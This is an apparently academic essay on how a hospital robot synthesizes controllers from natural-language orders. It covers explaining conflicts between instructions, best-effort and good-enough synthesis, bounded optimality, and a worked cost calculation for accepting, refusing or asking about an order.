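If the agent only says "no", the nurse doesn't know what to change. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) describes a system that traces a refusal to the user's own words. Raman, Lignos and colleagues presented an earlier version in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2013).

The system translates English commands into GR(1) and records which words produced each part of the formula. If no strategy satisfies the formula, the system looks for a minimal core, a set of requirements that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if any part of it is removed. When no trace satisfies the requirements, a SAT solver can often find the core by considering only the first few steps. When the environment can defeat the robot, the system uses the environment's winning strategy to limit the inputs it considers. If these methods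 don't apply, the system leaves out one safety condition at a time and repeats the realizability check, which takes longer.

In one example, a user gives a hospital robot four instructions: never use the camera in a restricted area, avoid the lounge, start in the central hall, and always keep the camera on. The central hall is restricted, so the robot cannot obey all four. The explanation of the conflict includes the rule about the lounge because, without it, the robot could switch on its camera while moving into the lounge, which is not restricted.

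When a conflict between instructions depends on the environment, a program can show it to the user through a game in which the user plays the robot. If the instructions are "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the program moves the person being followed into the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the program blocks the move and shows the instruction that forbids it.

Lignos and colleagues tested the system with 14 people who directed a simulated robot in a search for bombs. The system understood and carried out 526 of 559 commands, or 94.1%. This is evidence that it understands people, but it doesn't show that its refusals help them. The researchers excluded another 69 commands, some because the robot could not perform them in that setting. An explanation would matter most for the commands it could not perform.

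The method also works only if the check finishes, because a program cannot find the core of a conflict before it knows there is one. After a timeout, the robot's honest reason is "I could not work out in time whether I can also answer ward A." The robot can sometimes still find a conflict by testing the new order with each standing task separately, and a conflict with any one of them also gives it a short explanation.

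When a robot fails at a task in a hospital, the reason may be confidential. *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, by Li, Siva and colleagues, presents a system that takes privacy into account when a robot explains why it could not reach a place, and tests it in a simulated medical environment.

### Best-effort and good-enough strategies

If the check finishes and shows that the order is unrealizable, the robot can still try to carry it out. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, compare strategies by the environments they succeed against. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment the other does and at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other dominates.

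For the order "go to ward B", parking at ward A never succeeds. Entering ward B the first time the door opens succeeds unless the door stays shut forever, so this strategy dominates parking. A best-effort strategy always exists, and if the robot can guarantee success, every best-effort strategy guarantees it. The algorithm follows a winning strategy wherever one exists, and otherwise follows a strategy that would succeed if the environment cooperated.

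This definition can be unsafe because once success is impossible, every way of continuing counts equally as a best effort. If the hospital put the order and the rule about the theatre into a single formula, and the order can no longer be carried out, the robot could drive through the theatre and still count as making a best effort. A shield prevents this if the robot applies best effort only to the actions the shield allows.

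How a designer writes assumptions about the environment also matters. In one of the paper's examples, the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO has to load boxes at a port and will be dismantled if it stops too soon. If the designer writes the port's rules as the left side of an implication, a strategy of loading nothing at first can count as best effort, even though it always gets C-3PO dismantled. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin avoid this by comparing strategies only against environments that follow the rules.

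In *Good-Enough Synthesis*, Almagor and Kupferman (2020) instead require the agent to succeed on every "hopeful" input sequence, meaning one for which some output sequence would satisfy the specification. Suppose a robot is ordered to stay in ward B until released and also has the standing task of answering ward A. The inputs are hopeful if the release comes or ward A never calls. The robot can succeed on all of these by staying in ward B until its release and then moving to ward A for good. This matches the earlier reading that suspends the conflicting task, so ward A may again wait forever.

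A best-effort strategy always exists, but a good-enough one may not. If a robot is ordered to light a lamp now if and only if ward A will ever call, every input sequence is hopeful because one setting of the lamp satisfies the order, but the robot cannot know which. Either setting is a best effort, but neither is good enough because each fails on some input sequences.

Both methods help when an order is unrealizable, but not when the check is too slow. Best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis, so although the paper's subtitle is "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", it is no easier in the worst case. For good-enough synthesis from LTL, *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) notes that the doubly exponential determinization dominates the complexity. For tasks that end, *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports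 that its best-effort method scales well, but a robot whose ordinary check has timed out can't rely on that.

### Deciding how long to compute

An exact solver's answer may be worthless by the time it arrives. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent "calculatively rational" if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started. They propose a different standard, bounded optimality. An agent meets it if its program has the highest expected value V of all the programs l that its machine M can run, given the environments **E** it may face:

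l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**).

The delay counts in this comparison, since V measures what happens in the world while the program is running.

When an agent knows the running time and quality of each decision procedure available to it, its best choice can be proved. With a fixed deadline, it should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead lowers the value of the result by c, it should run the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time.

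An uncertain deadline can make a faster, lower-quality procedure the better choice. In their example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slowest procedure alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because it has only a 30% chance of finishing. The middle one has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the fastest one first and then the middle one also gives 0.25, because the early answer makes up for the delay. A robot that doesn't know how long the nurse will wait faces the same kind of choice between a quick template and a full solver.

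These results are for decisions made as separate episodes, like sorting one letter, but every order a robot accepts makes the next one harder to check.

An anytime algorithm returns better results the longer it runs, so the agent can stop it at any moment. A single realizability check is not an anytime algorithm because it usually provides nothing useful until it finishes. But the earlier method of checking standing tasks one at a time becomes an anytime procedure once the robot knows that the order is safe, because the set of tasks it can keep grows as it works.

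The robot also has to decide when to stop. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarizes two cases from Russell and Wefald's work in which a computation is not worthwhile: the delay outweighs the benefit, or the result cannot change what the agent does. Making this decision also takes time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study how to divide resources between deciding how to solve a problem and solving it. When a robot has only seconds to act, it makes sense for engineers to work out the rules in advance.

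### A worked example

Suppose wrongly accepting an order carries a loss of 100, wrongly refusing one carries a loss of 5, and correct decisions carry no loss. Let p be the probability that the order is compatible with the robot's commitments. The expected loss is 100(1 − p) for accepting and 5p for refusing, so accepting is better only if p is above 100/105, or about 95.2%.

Now suppose the robot can ask a question that costs 1 and always settles the matter.

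| Probability that the order is compatible | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing | Cost of asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Refuse |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 90% | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 97% | 3 | 4.85 | 1 | Ask |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Accept |

Asking is best whenever p is between 20% and 99%, assuming the nurse's answer always settles the matter. Real answers don't always do so. If the answer settles the matter only with probability r, asking is worthwhile when r times the expected loss from the better of accepting and refusing is more than 1. That loss is never more than about 4.8, so a question that settles the matter in fewer than about one case in five is never worth asking.

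The same reasoning gives a rule for searching longer. Let m be the expected cost of the robot's best option now, f the chance that the solver finishes within the next minute, and c the cost of a minute's delay. If an unfinished search tells the robot nothing, another minute pays when

f × m > c.

In Egolf and colleagues' experiment, ltlsynt left some specifications unsolved after a minute. It solved at most 45% of these in the next nine minutes, or about 5% per minute. If p is 90% and nobody is available to ask, m is 4.5 and another minute is worth at most about 0.2. If the robot can ask a reliable question, m is 1 and another minute is worth at most about 0.05. So the easier it is to ask, the sooner the robot should stop searching.

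Looking only one minute ahead can be a mistake. If a check takes three minutes, the first minute has no value by this rule, although all three together might be worth the wait. The robot should therefore compare several possible stopping times.

### Where would the probabilities come from?

The hospital could finish the slow checks overnight and record how often each type of order turned out to be compatible. It could also estimate f by recording how long the solver took. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes a related approach, in which an agent uses incomplete knowledge of its own problem-solving performance to decide how much effort to spend before acting. It discusses an application in a high-stakes area of medicine.

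The robot should update its probability that the order is compatible while it waits for the solver. Suppose 97% of orders like the nurse's are compatible, so the robot would accept if it didn't search or ask a question. Suppose also that the solver finishes within a minute on 90% of compatible orders but only 60% of conflicting ones. If a minute passes without an answer, the probability that the order is compatible falls to 89%. The expected loss is now 11 from accepting and 4.5 from refusing, so the robot should refuse an order it would have accepted a minute earlier. If the solver were usually faster on conflicting orders, the lack of an answer would be a reason to accept.

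Translating the order into a formula adds uncertainty. If the translator is right 95% of the time and a mistranslation is as bad as a wrong acceptance, the robot's confidence stays just below the 95.2% threshold even after a solver proves that the formula is compatible. The robot should therefore confirm the order with the nurse before accepting it.

The meaning of the cost of 100 is also unclear. The tasks conflict because the door in the earlier example jams once in 10,000 visits, but if being trapped costs 100, the expected cost of accepting is only 0.01. By that calculation, the robot should accept even if it knows about the conflict, which gives up the guarantee that realizability was supposed to provide. Safety requirements should therefore stay in the shield, where lower costs elsewhere cannot outweigh them.

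Past frequencies also stop being useful if someone chooses orders to exploit them. An attacker who learned that the robot accepts orders after a timeout could look for conflicting orders that its solver handles slowly. When the robot cannot trust the person giving an order, it should accept the order only with a proof.
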